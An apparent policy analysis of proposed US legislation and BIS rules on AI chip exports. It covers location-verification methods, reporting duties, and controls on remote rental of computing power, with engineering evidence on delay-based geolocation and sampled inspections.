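A company could instead attest at intervals that it can account for all its chips. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or be an entity that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The 2025 drafts did not mention repair or disposal, though a chip could easily go missing during either. The amendment doesn't specify what a reliable foreign company would have to show.

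In a third method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip's software or firmware answers. The delay before the answer arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server. Commerce may also accept any other method, or a combination, that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted. Software that monitors inventory could qualify. On 30 November Nvidia said that neoclouds abroad that buy its chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track chips for US government audits.

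Commerce chooses among these methods after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and its choice may vary by region and by company. Sellers could choose a method only if Commerce's rule let them. Commerce has to impose the requirement only so far as it is consistent with the recommendations in its own report to Congress, so cautious recommendations would limit the rule. The requirement also covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. A better method invented in 2028 could be added only through the later studies, and Commerce could decline to require it even if a study recommended it.

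The timetable is tight for a new system. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by 18 July 2027, propose a rule by 16 September and issue the final rule by 20 December. That would leave 95 days to collect public comments and settle the final wording.

Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips without such checks. The 2025 drafts required seven days' notice to Congress before a waiver, while the June amendment requires 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Outsiders would have little influence, because the amendment adopts the provisions of the Export Control Reform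 Act (ECRA) that keep much company information confidential and exempt most BIS decisions from ordinary court review.

### Kill switches and geofencing

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Geofencing makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside an approved area. The bill states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, and gives kill switches and geofencing as examples. It does not forbid either one, although supporters sometimes describe it as ruling out both. The same clause preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers under ECRA, so a future administration could try to use those powers to impose a kill switch.

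The clause does protect companies from the argument that Congress ordered such a feature, which matters when they sell to foreign governments that fear one. The same applies to hardware. The 2025 drafts said Commerce did not have to require a "hardware-based" location mechanism, which could have covered methods using security features already on the chip. The June amendment refers only to mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could therefore require new firmware that uses an existing security key without going beyond what the section directs.

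### The duty to report

In the 2025 texts, anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered chip had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that the chip was somewhere other than the place on the application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Because sellers had to report only what they learned, the duty gave them a reason not to ask many questions.

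The June amendment reverses this. Companies would have to report when the check *fails to confirm* that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, so a chip that stopped responding could trigger a report without any evidence of smuggling. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. But under the amendment, the final rule "may" include this duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

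The new trigger also does not cover some cases that the old one did. Suppose a chip is moved without permission from Malaysia to Thailand and still answers its signal from there. Under the 2025 drafts, a seller that learned of the move would have had to report it. Under the June wording, the check could confirm that the chip was not in a destination of concern, so nobody would have to report the move, even though Thailand might only be a stop on the way to China.

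### A thousand chips for Malaysia

In this example, Commerce has issued its final rule, and an American server maker sells 1,000 Nvidia chips, eight in each of 125 servers, to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The act doesn't determine whether the sale needs a licence. Under the 2023 controls, it might not need one if the buyer has no Chinese owner, but the location check would apply anyway. The example assumes that BIS requires a licence and that the application names the buyer and the building.

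BIS first has to decide which check fits this buyer. It might require a yearly inspection and a daily signal here, but accept an attestation from Microsoft for a data centre Microsoft owns nearby. The server maker, as exporter, must make sure the chips it ships have the required mechanism. If that mechanism is a signal, Nvidia would in practice have to supply the software, but the amendment leaves it to BIS to decide which company is responsible for what. TSMC, which makes the chips but doesn't design them, has no duty to provide a mechanism.

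BIS is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It can demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export of the chips. The 2025 drafts required this information only from holders of a licence or other authorisation. The wider wording could cover Nvidia, a distributor and probably the Malaysian operator, because it guards the building.

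Eight months later a check finds 124 servers. The missing one might be at a repair shop, switched off or sold. The amendment sets no tolerance for small losses, so eight missing chips out of 1,000 count. Somebody now has the "reasonable time" to find the server, but BIS has to decide who that is and how many days they get. If the rule includes a reporting duty and the server is not found, BIS receives a report. The amendment requires Commerce to ask the public which companies should have to send such reports, so the duty could apply to Nvidia, the server maker or the operator.

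If the rule has no reporting duty, the server maker could well not have to report what it learned, unless its licence required it to. Existing regulations would still forbid the maker to service or resell the server if it knew that someone had diverted it illegally.

A report would not trigger any automatic action, and the eight chips would keep working wherever they are. BIS may verify the server's ownership and location, but its officers would normally need the Malaysian government's cooperation to enter the building. BIS could also refuse the buyer's next licence or open an investigation. Breaking the new rule would violate ECRA, which allows civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value and criminal penalties for wilful violations. Failing to install the mechanism would clearly be a violation, but it is less clear whether an honest seller would be liable for a server that its customer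 sold on, since the amendment sets no standard of care.

### What the menu gains and gives up

The menu makes the law less dependent on a single technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry them out. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing. If the association is right, the May 2025 bill might have stopped exports or forced Commerce to accept a token mechanism. Under the menu, Commerce could use inspections instead. It could also inspect secure sites that block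 outside signals, and reserve the most expensive checks for the riskiest buyers.

In return, Congress would give up any guaranteed level of assurance. An attestation depends on the honesty and record-keeping of the company making it. It may be good enough from a large American cloud company with much to lose, but it is much weaker from a small operator that Commerce has simply declared reliable. An inspection provides independent evidence, but only for the day of the visit. With one inspection a year, a server that disappeared at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average.

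Inspecting a sample of servers would be cheaper than counting them all and could catch large-scale diversion, but only a full count would reliably catch a single missing server. An inspector who checked 12 of the 125 server positions at random would have just under a 10 per cent chance of finding the single empty one. If half the servers had gone, the chance of missing all the gaps would be well under one in 1,000.

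Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that operators with notice could move incriminating objects out before the auditors arrived. Rehman wants visits at random or at very short notice, with nuclear inspections as the model. The worry is sound, but diverted chips leave empty racks, so a dishonest operator would usually want to bring in borrowed or dummy servers for the day rather than move anything out. Inspectors would need to match serial numbers as well as arrive unannounced, and the June amendment requires neither.

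Funding would also limit how much the government could check. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. At roughly $200,000 a year per official, that would pay for about ten people. They could write the rules and read the reports but could hardly inspect data centres around the world, so companies or private auditors would have to do most of the checking.

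Leaving the method to Commerce is reasonable while engineers and the industry still disagree about what works. Leaving reporting optional is much harder to defend because, whatever the method, a failed check is of little use if BIS never hears about it. Requiring reporting and setting a minimum frequency for checks would have kept most of the flexibility. The June amendment lets Commerce decide how much assurance is enough, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Mast as wanting "confidence" that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military.

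Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. The June amendment directs Commerce to study mechanisms that could show whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip, but the requirement itself covers only diversion. All 1,000 chips could stay in their approved building in Malaysia and pass every inspection while the operator rented them to a company in Shanghai.

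## What the texts say about rented computing power

Until 19 November 2026, the Malaysian operator could usually have rented all 1,000 chips to the company in Shanghai without a US licence. A BIS rule that took effect that day covers the largest rentals of this kind. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS broader power over rentals. The defence bill of 8 December would go further by obliging BIS to require licences, according to Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official.

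### Why renting was not exporting

The distinction between moving a chip and selling time on it dates to January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how its rules apply) concluding that its rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

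The distinction mattered much more once BIS restricted AI chips in 2022. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for changing this in the House debate of 12 January 2026, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Supporters call the gap a loophole. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, more cautiously calls it a "perceived" one. That caution is fair because cloud companies that rented to Chinese customers were relying on BIS's own published reading of the law.

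Some rentals were already illegal. A "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company) needs a licence to support work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to support certain foreign military intelligence services. Renting out computers can count as support, so an American cloud company could not knowingly rent chips to a Chinese missile designer without a licence. The restriction does not apply to the Malaysian operator, which is not a US person, but it would apply to an American engineer on its staff.

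BIS extended these restrictions slightly in guidance issued on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. It warned that a company might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider that would use them to train models for Chinese customers, but only if the exporter knew that the models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training stayed legal, and an exporter will seldom know how its customer's customers plan to use a model that has not yet been trained.

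In January 2024 Commerce also proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure, and foreign companies reselling it, should verify their foreign customers' identities. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses and the names of corporate customers' ultimate owners, and tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, not export control law, and didn't cover foreign operators that owned their own chips. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

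### What BIS has required since November

BIS (2026) announced the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying they had never seen another BIS rule written outside BIS.

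The rule does not turn renting into exporting. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips abroad, or to change their use within a foreign country, when the person doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the details. A customer counts if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre. In Nvidia chips, that is

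- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s, or
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

At the speed Meta achieved with its H100s, 760 H200s would need about four years to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. A company that stays under the threshold can therefore do useful work but cannot train a leading model in a reasonable time. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large job between connected buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, which would work quite well for running a finished model for many users but poorly for training a large one.

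The part about changes in use covers the Malaysian operator. If it received its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to the company in Shanghai, it needs a licence for the change, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is indirect, possibly because the chips had arrived and the Chinese customers had logged in before the rule existed, which left BIS with no new transaction to punish. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

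The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to Stan. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports. A sale of 1,000 chips to a Malaysian operator now needs a licence even if the operator has no Chinese owner or customer.

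Chips in the United States appear to fall outside the remote-access requirement. It applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and none of these has happened to a chip in Virginia. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips there could be in a better legal position than one that rents them in Malaysia.

### Two bills under one name

The House bill, H.R. 2683, and the Senate bill, S. 3519, share the title Remote Access Security Act but differ in nearly every definition. The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network, from a location other than the item's, if the commerce secretary finds that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The item can be anything under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that are not on any control list.

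"Foreign person" is just as broad. In export law, it covers any individual who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and any company organised outside the United States, such as a German carmaker. Before the vote, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told the House that the bill dealt with persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the text the House passed contains no such list.

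His description fits the Senate bill, S. 3519, much better. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that the bill applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips. The user must be a "foreign person of concern", meaning the government of one of those places, an entity located or headquartered there, or a person subject to its jurisdiction. The user must also get access through a "cloud infrastructure service".

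That last phrase is the target of the brief's main criticism. The bill borrows its meaning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, which sorts cloud services by how much the provider manages:

- With *infrastructure as a service*, the customer rents processors, storage and networks and installs its own software.
- With *platform as a service*, the customer brings code and data, and the provider runs the machines and operating systems underneath.
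- With *software as a service*, the customer uses a finished program, such as web email or a chatbot.

S. 3519 covers only infrastructure. It would apply to a Chinese developer that rented 10,000 bare servers, but the developer could avoid it by sending its code and data to a managed training platform and training the same model on the same chips. IAPS recommends extending the bill to platform services, including any that let a customer train, fine-tune or operate an AI model, while still limiting it to items on the control list.

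The criticism is sound, because the way a rental is packaged and sold has little to do with its risk. But the proposed fix still depends on product categories, and providers can redesign their products. BIS's November rule is a better test for training because it measures how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, whatever the service is called. Another weakness of the Senate definition, as IAPS reports it, is that it lacks the BIS rule's explicit test for foreign subsidiaries with a Chinese parent.

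The House bill has the opposite problem. It covers any network connection, so it appears to include software services too. Someone in Paris who types a question into an American chatbot is using a controlled chip remotely, so the commerce secretary could regulate that use after finding a serious risk. IAPS points out that this could give BIS clear authority over access to AI models as well as chips.

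The question has already come up. In a letter, the commerce secretary told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence. It referred to sending or taking a model out of the country, so it was unclear whether using one over the internet counted. Anthropic shut off access to the models, so it evidently read the letter broadly. IAPS sees a case for letting Congress decide what BIS may control here, with explicit limits, so that the government relies less on powers designed for other purposes.

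### A power and a duty

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) directs the president to control exports, and H.R. 2683 adds remote access to the activities covered by that directive. Use over a network counts as remote access only after the secretary has found a serious risk. The bill sets no deadline for that finding, so a secretary who never made one would have no remote access to regulate.

The bill's supporters described it differently. Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that it "demands that the administration act". Huizenga said that it gave administrations authority and flexibility, and Baumgartner said that Commerce "can" require a licence. Huizenga's and Baumgartner's accounts match the text. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, including their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.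 Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, resubmitted its wording as an amendment on 29 June 2026 (US House of Representatives, 2026).

The defence bill differs in kind because the licence requirement that Shepardson and Freifeld report would be mandatory. The table compares it with the two bills and the rule in force.

| Text | Items | Users | Services | Action by Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
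| H.R. 2683 | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Any foreign person | Any network connection | May regulate after finding a serious risk |
| S. 3519 | Items on the Commerce Control List | Governments, entities and persons of China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Infrastructure as a service | May regulate |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Any, above 12 million TPP | Requires a licence to ship the chips abroad or change their use there |
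| Defence bill of 8 December 2026 | AI chips | Left open in McGuire's summary | Left open in McGuire's summary | Must issue a licence requirement |

The effect of the duty depends on what would satisfy it. BIS might argue that its November rule is enough. But that rule requires a licence for moving chips or changing their use, so if the statute demanded a licence for the access itself, BIS would need a new rule, perhaps one that also covered data centres in the United States. A duty would also make it harder for a later administration to drop the licence requirement, as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule. It would do less to stop BIS from weakening the requirement, because unless the statute fixed a threshold, BIS could raise its own from 12 million TPP to 120 million and still require licences.

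Since the House vote in January, BIS has extended its controls to the largest foreign rentals without the new power that then seemed to be the main thing missing. The power alone would still add a firmer legal basis, a way to license the service directly and authority over chips in the United States, but these gains are smaller than the sponsors' speeches suggested. The duty in the defence bill matters more because BIS has reversed its chip policy so often.

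### Three customers

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai rents 10,000 H200s in Malaysia. The chips total 158 million TPP, about 13 times the BIS threshold, so the operator needs a licence to obtain new chips or to assign existing ones to this customer. Under H.R. 2683, the company is a foreign person and the chips are under US jurisdiction, but BIS could regulate the rental only after the secretary found a serious risk. S. 3519 would cover the rental if the company used bare servers, but not if it used a managed platform. A licence requirement under the defence bill would make little sense if it excluded this customer.

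If the company's Singapore subsidiary rents 64 H200s, the chips total about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold. That is enough to run eight copies of the largest Llama 3.1 model, one on each eight-chip server. The subsidiary falls within the BIS rule because its parent is Chinese, but the rental alone is too small to trigger the licence requirement. The operator still has to count the rental, and twelve such subsidiaries in one data centre would have 768 chips between them, enough to put the building just over the threshold.

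*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (CM Trade Law, 2026) describes guidance under which a seller would need a licence to sell the same subsidiary even one of the 64 chips. The rule in force therefore does not meet Huizenga's standard, since a company can still rent hundreds of chips that it cannot freely buy. H.R. 2683 would let BIS close that gap, because the subsidiary is a foreign person whoever owns it. S. 3519 would reach the subsidiary only if a company organised in Singapore is "subject to the jurisdiction" of China because its parent is there. If it is not, the parent could avoid the bill by signing its contracts through Singapore. The defence bill would reach the subsidiary only if BIS or Congress set the threshold low enough.

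The third customer is a Chinese doctoral student at an American university who runs jobs on the campus cluster. Existing law restricts sharing certain technical information with foreign nationals inside the United States, but computing time is not technical information. The BIS rule does not apply either, because the chips have not left the country and the student is not a company.

H.R. 2683 is less clear. It requires the user to be in a different place from the chip, but not abroad. Its wording covers a student who logs in from a nearby library, provided the student has no green card and the secretary has found a serious risk. S. 3519 is unclear on two points. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio may or may not be subject to Chinese jurisdiction, and a cluster that queues researchers' jobs is not clearly infrastructure as a service. Whether the defence bill covers such students depends on whether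 its licence requirement applies to individuals and chips inside the United States. No speaker in the House debate mentioned students. A sentence excluding academic use of computers in the United States would have removed the doubt for universities that recruit abroad.

### What a provider can find out

A licence requirement only works if the provider can recognise the customers who need one. The provider can check a company's registration, ask for identity documents and see which bank account pays the bill. It can also ask who owns the company, although the answer is harder to verify when the owners own it through holding companies in places with closed registers. Ownership is the most important check because the BIS rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. An internet address is weak evidence of location, because a customer in Shanghai can route its connection through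 Singapore in minutes.

The provider knows exactly how much computing power a customer uses, because it charges for it, and can often see the pattern of use. A training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's use rises and falls through the day. The provider can use these patterns to distinguish a large training run from a chatbot fairly well, but not to tell whether the model will translate documents or pick military targets. To learn that, it would have to read the customer's code and data, which contracts often forbid and encryption can prevent. Rules that depend on the purpose of a job, like the May 2025 guidance, are therefore much harder to apply than rules that depend on ownership and volume.

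Resellers make it hard to check even who owns the company using the chips. A Malaysian operator might rent 10,000 chips to a firm in Singapore, which rents them to a firm in Dubai, which serves a company in Shanghai. The operator sees only the Singaporean firm. The BIS rule depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability, and a company cannot escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. The operator has good reason to ask who will use the chips if its customer has four employees and no product, but it may honestly not know if the customer is an established reseller with hundreds of clients.

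The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked for more information from companies that need a licence from it. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list certain remote users. A similar condition on licences for Malaysia or Singapore would revive part of the 2024 proposal and also cover foreign operators, which that proposal largely left out.

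H.R. 2683 could apply to careless as well as deliberate conduct, since it covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The phrase describes the access, not the provider, so it is unclear whose carelessness would count. The bill keeps the existing standard of proof for crimes, so a careless provider might face a civil fine but not prison.

### Cost, privacy and lost customers

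Cloud companies and their trade groups have objected to customer checks since the 2024 proposal. They argue that verifying every foreign customer is expensive and catches few offenders, because a determined one will present clean papers. The November threshold partly addresses this objection. A provider with 300 H200s cannot exceed the threshold on its own and has little to check unless its site is linked to others. A larger provider has to add up all its Chinese-owned customers across linked sites, so it needs to know who owns even the small ones. That work is harder for a neocloud with 5,000 chips and a two-person legal department than for Amazon, which can spread it over millions of accounts. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up as the key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

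The privacy objection is weak against checks on customers' identity and ownership, which banks have carried out for decades. It is much stronger against any duty to inspect what customers run. A hospital in Munich that trains a model on patient records would have good reason to leave an American provider that might have to look at those records. None of the four texts appears to require such inspection, but a rule that depended on the purpose of a computing job would push providers towards it.

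Providers also fear that customers will go elsewhere. This was a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, which bound American companies and their resellers but left foreign competitors free to rent out the same Nvidia chips without checking their customers. The objection is weaker against a control that applies to the chip regardless of who operates it. A Malaysian operator with H200s is now under the same rule as Microsoft, so a large Chinese customer that wants to avoid a licence has to accept smaller rentals, find a provider willing to break the rule or use chips outside US control, such as Huawei's. The broad House definition raises a similar concern, because if any foreign person's access might one day need a licence, a German carmaker has a reason to prefer a European provider and perhaps, in time, non-American chips.

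The sponsors have mostly replied with security arguments. Lawler told the House that controls are "only as strong as the weakest link". FDD Action (2026), the advocacy group that backs the chip bills, lists remote cloud access, smuggling and China's own chip production as ways Beijing is closing the gap. Baumgartner argued that if the government can forbid the export of a technology, it should be able to control its use from abroad. These are good arguments for giving BIS the power, but they leave open how widely BIS should use it. All four members who spoke in the January debate supported the bill, and none discussed customers' privacy, the cost to providers or the business providers might lose.

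## Engineering evidence on location checks

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among signals, inspections and company statements, so the law's effectiveness would depend on that choice. Engineers have studied the signal method most closely. For more than twenty years, researchers have located ordinary internet servers by timing their responses, but trials on AI chips are recent and small.

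### How a delay limits distance

The landmark, a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

During the round trip the signal covers the distance twice, and the chip spends some of the time producing the signature. Therefore

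distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer within 5 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Malaysia. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. Even if the chip took no time to sign, it can be at most

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away.

The chip is not in mainland China, because the nearest part of the mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. Any answer within 13 milliseconds would rule out the mainland, since light needs longer than that to go 2,000 km and back. The 5-millisecond answer doesn't show that the chip is in the right building, or even the right country, because Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra all lie within 750 km.

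The landmark should subtract only the processing time that the chip cannot avoid. If it allowed 3 milliseconds for a signature that took 1, it would place the chip up to 300 km nearer than the evidence supports. Subtracting nothing is safest and makes the circle only slightly wider.

### Why slow networks cause false alarms

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024), which started much of this work, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. It covers 11,050 km, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. Brass and Aarne also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

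Detours and congestion can only add to the delay, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. A slow answer doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. If the Malaysian chip took 30 milliseconds to answer, the formula would allow a distance of up to 4,500 km, a range that includes most of China, but the chip might still be in Malaysia on a poor connection.

The number of inconclusive answers depends on the signal speed used to calculate distance. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels at about 200 km a millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne worked through a case with a landmark in Osaka and real network timings. A chip in Tokyo answers with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, so at fibre speed it is at most 933 km from the landmark, which rules out China. A chip moved to Shanghai has a delay of 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 km away, which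 calls for an investigation.

The Tokyo result assumes that nobody has a faster route than ordinary fibre cable. At the speed of light in a vacuum, which no route can exceed, the same 4.665 milliseconds allow 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai from Osaka, so the honest chip would fail this stricter test. Brass and Aarne tried the vacuum limit on real timings and thought it might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

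Repeating the measurement helps with congestion, because the landmark can keep the fastest of many replies, but it does not help when the route is always long. A nearer landmark solves that problem, and one in Tokyo would easily have settled the Tokyo case.

### What the chip's key has to protect

A quick answer proves that something holding the chip's key is close to the landmark. But if someone has copied the key, the chip itself could be elsewhere, so the method's physics is stronger than its hardware security.

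Current chips have some of the features that location checks need. Nvidia's H100 can already prove its identity with a built-in key, and Brass and Aarne expected that a firmware update could add the rest. But an AI chip usually can't run the whole exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. That processor must not be able to produce the chip's signatures itself.

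Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that an adversary with physical access to a chip, which any smuggler would have, might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which are much harder to copy than a key. In small tests, their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. It would be much harder to build a system that could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips despite years of ageing and changes in temperature.

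Firmware security is also in doubt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reverting to older firmware is probably not secure enough, and that new chips may be necessary. It still rates delay-based tracking as highly feasible, but over two to four years. The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline would suit a software update for existing chips much better than a redesign.

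How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to evade the check. Brass and Aarne distinguish companies that are very afraid of being caught, companies that will spend money on cheating but want to stay hidden, and states that don't mind being caught. They expect an imperfect system to deter the companies and make cheating harder for the states without stopping them. That seems about right for export control, since the people who move chips illegally tend to be resellers and shell companies that need to keep buying. But a location check is unlikely to work against a Chinese intelligence agency with a few hundred chips.

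### Designs and trials

The most detailed public design is an unsigned document that shares its title with the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and draws on interviews with seven network and security professors. It would work as follows:

1. The operator of the system rents landmarks from cloud companies, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to one another, which shows how delay relates to distance on the real network.
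3. The data centre opens its firewall to the landmarks.
4. The chip proves its identity with a certificate from its manufacturer.
5. Each landmark within range measures the delay about 20 times and keeps the shortest.
6. The landmarks combine their distances to mark out a region where the chip probably is.
7. The system repeats the process over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

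Calibration makes the estimate more precise but weakens the physical guarantee. The design uses a curve that holds for about 95 per cent of the landmarks' measurements, so an unusually fast connection can make a chip look nearer than it is. A sensible system for detecting smuggling would use calibrated estimates to choose which chips to examine and the light-speed limit to determine which can safely be cleared.

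Published tests suggest that location checks are accurate enough for most countries. The same document reports that Kohls and Diaz located servers in Europe to within 100 km in 2022, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (roughly 100 km) and describes this as enough to identify the country almost perfectly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

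Half of all estimates are less accurate than the median, and whether 100 km is precise enough depends on the nearest border. It is ample for Malaysia but barely enough for Taiwan or Hanoi, which are less than 200 km from mainland China and would need many landmarks close to the data centres. The two tests also took place in Europe and the United States, which have some of the densest networks in the world. According to the design document, providers in less developed regions may send domestic traffic abroad and back, and accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing. Such a test would be most useful in Southeast Asia.

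The evidence is thinner for AI chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report a successful prototype, which they describe as rudimentary, on Nvidia H100s. The H100 demonstration covered by Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* used ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that nobody would have to build a worldwide network from scratch. It shows that an existing chip can take part in the exchange, but not how often thousands of chips in their declared locations would fail the check, or how well the keys would withstand a determined attack.

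Brass and Aarne thought a few dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, while the later IAPS estimate in Transformer's article is 100 to 500. Even a network of that size would cost no more than $12.5 million a year by Avellar and Grunewald's figures, so the cost of landmarks is not the main obstacle.

A bigger limitation is that the method works only on a chip that is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, so the method would not detect diversion on the way to the data centre when it happens. A smuggled chip might never contact a landmark at all. The only evidence would then be the missing response, which is useful only if BIS knows which chips should be responding. Both IAPS papers therefore recommend a central register of chips.

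Chips that have not been diverted can also stop responding to location checks because they break down. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, engineers replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year, and a fleet of a million would lose 4,500. Each loss could look like a diversion until somebody produced the repair record.

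### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector can see a chip that is switched off, which a landmark can't, but visiting every chip is out of the question. The usual answer is a random sample. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that one random check finds its chip in place is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* checks all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

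n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p).

The inspector needs about 59 checks if 5 per cent of the chips are missing, and about 298 if 1 per cent are.

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so as long as the fleet is large, 59 checks work as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. Small thefts are harder to detect. If eight chips are stolen from a fleet of 100,000, even 298 checks have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding one missing.

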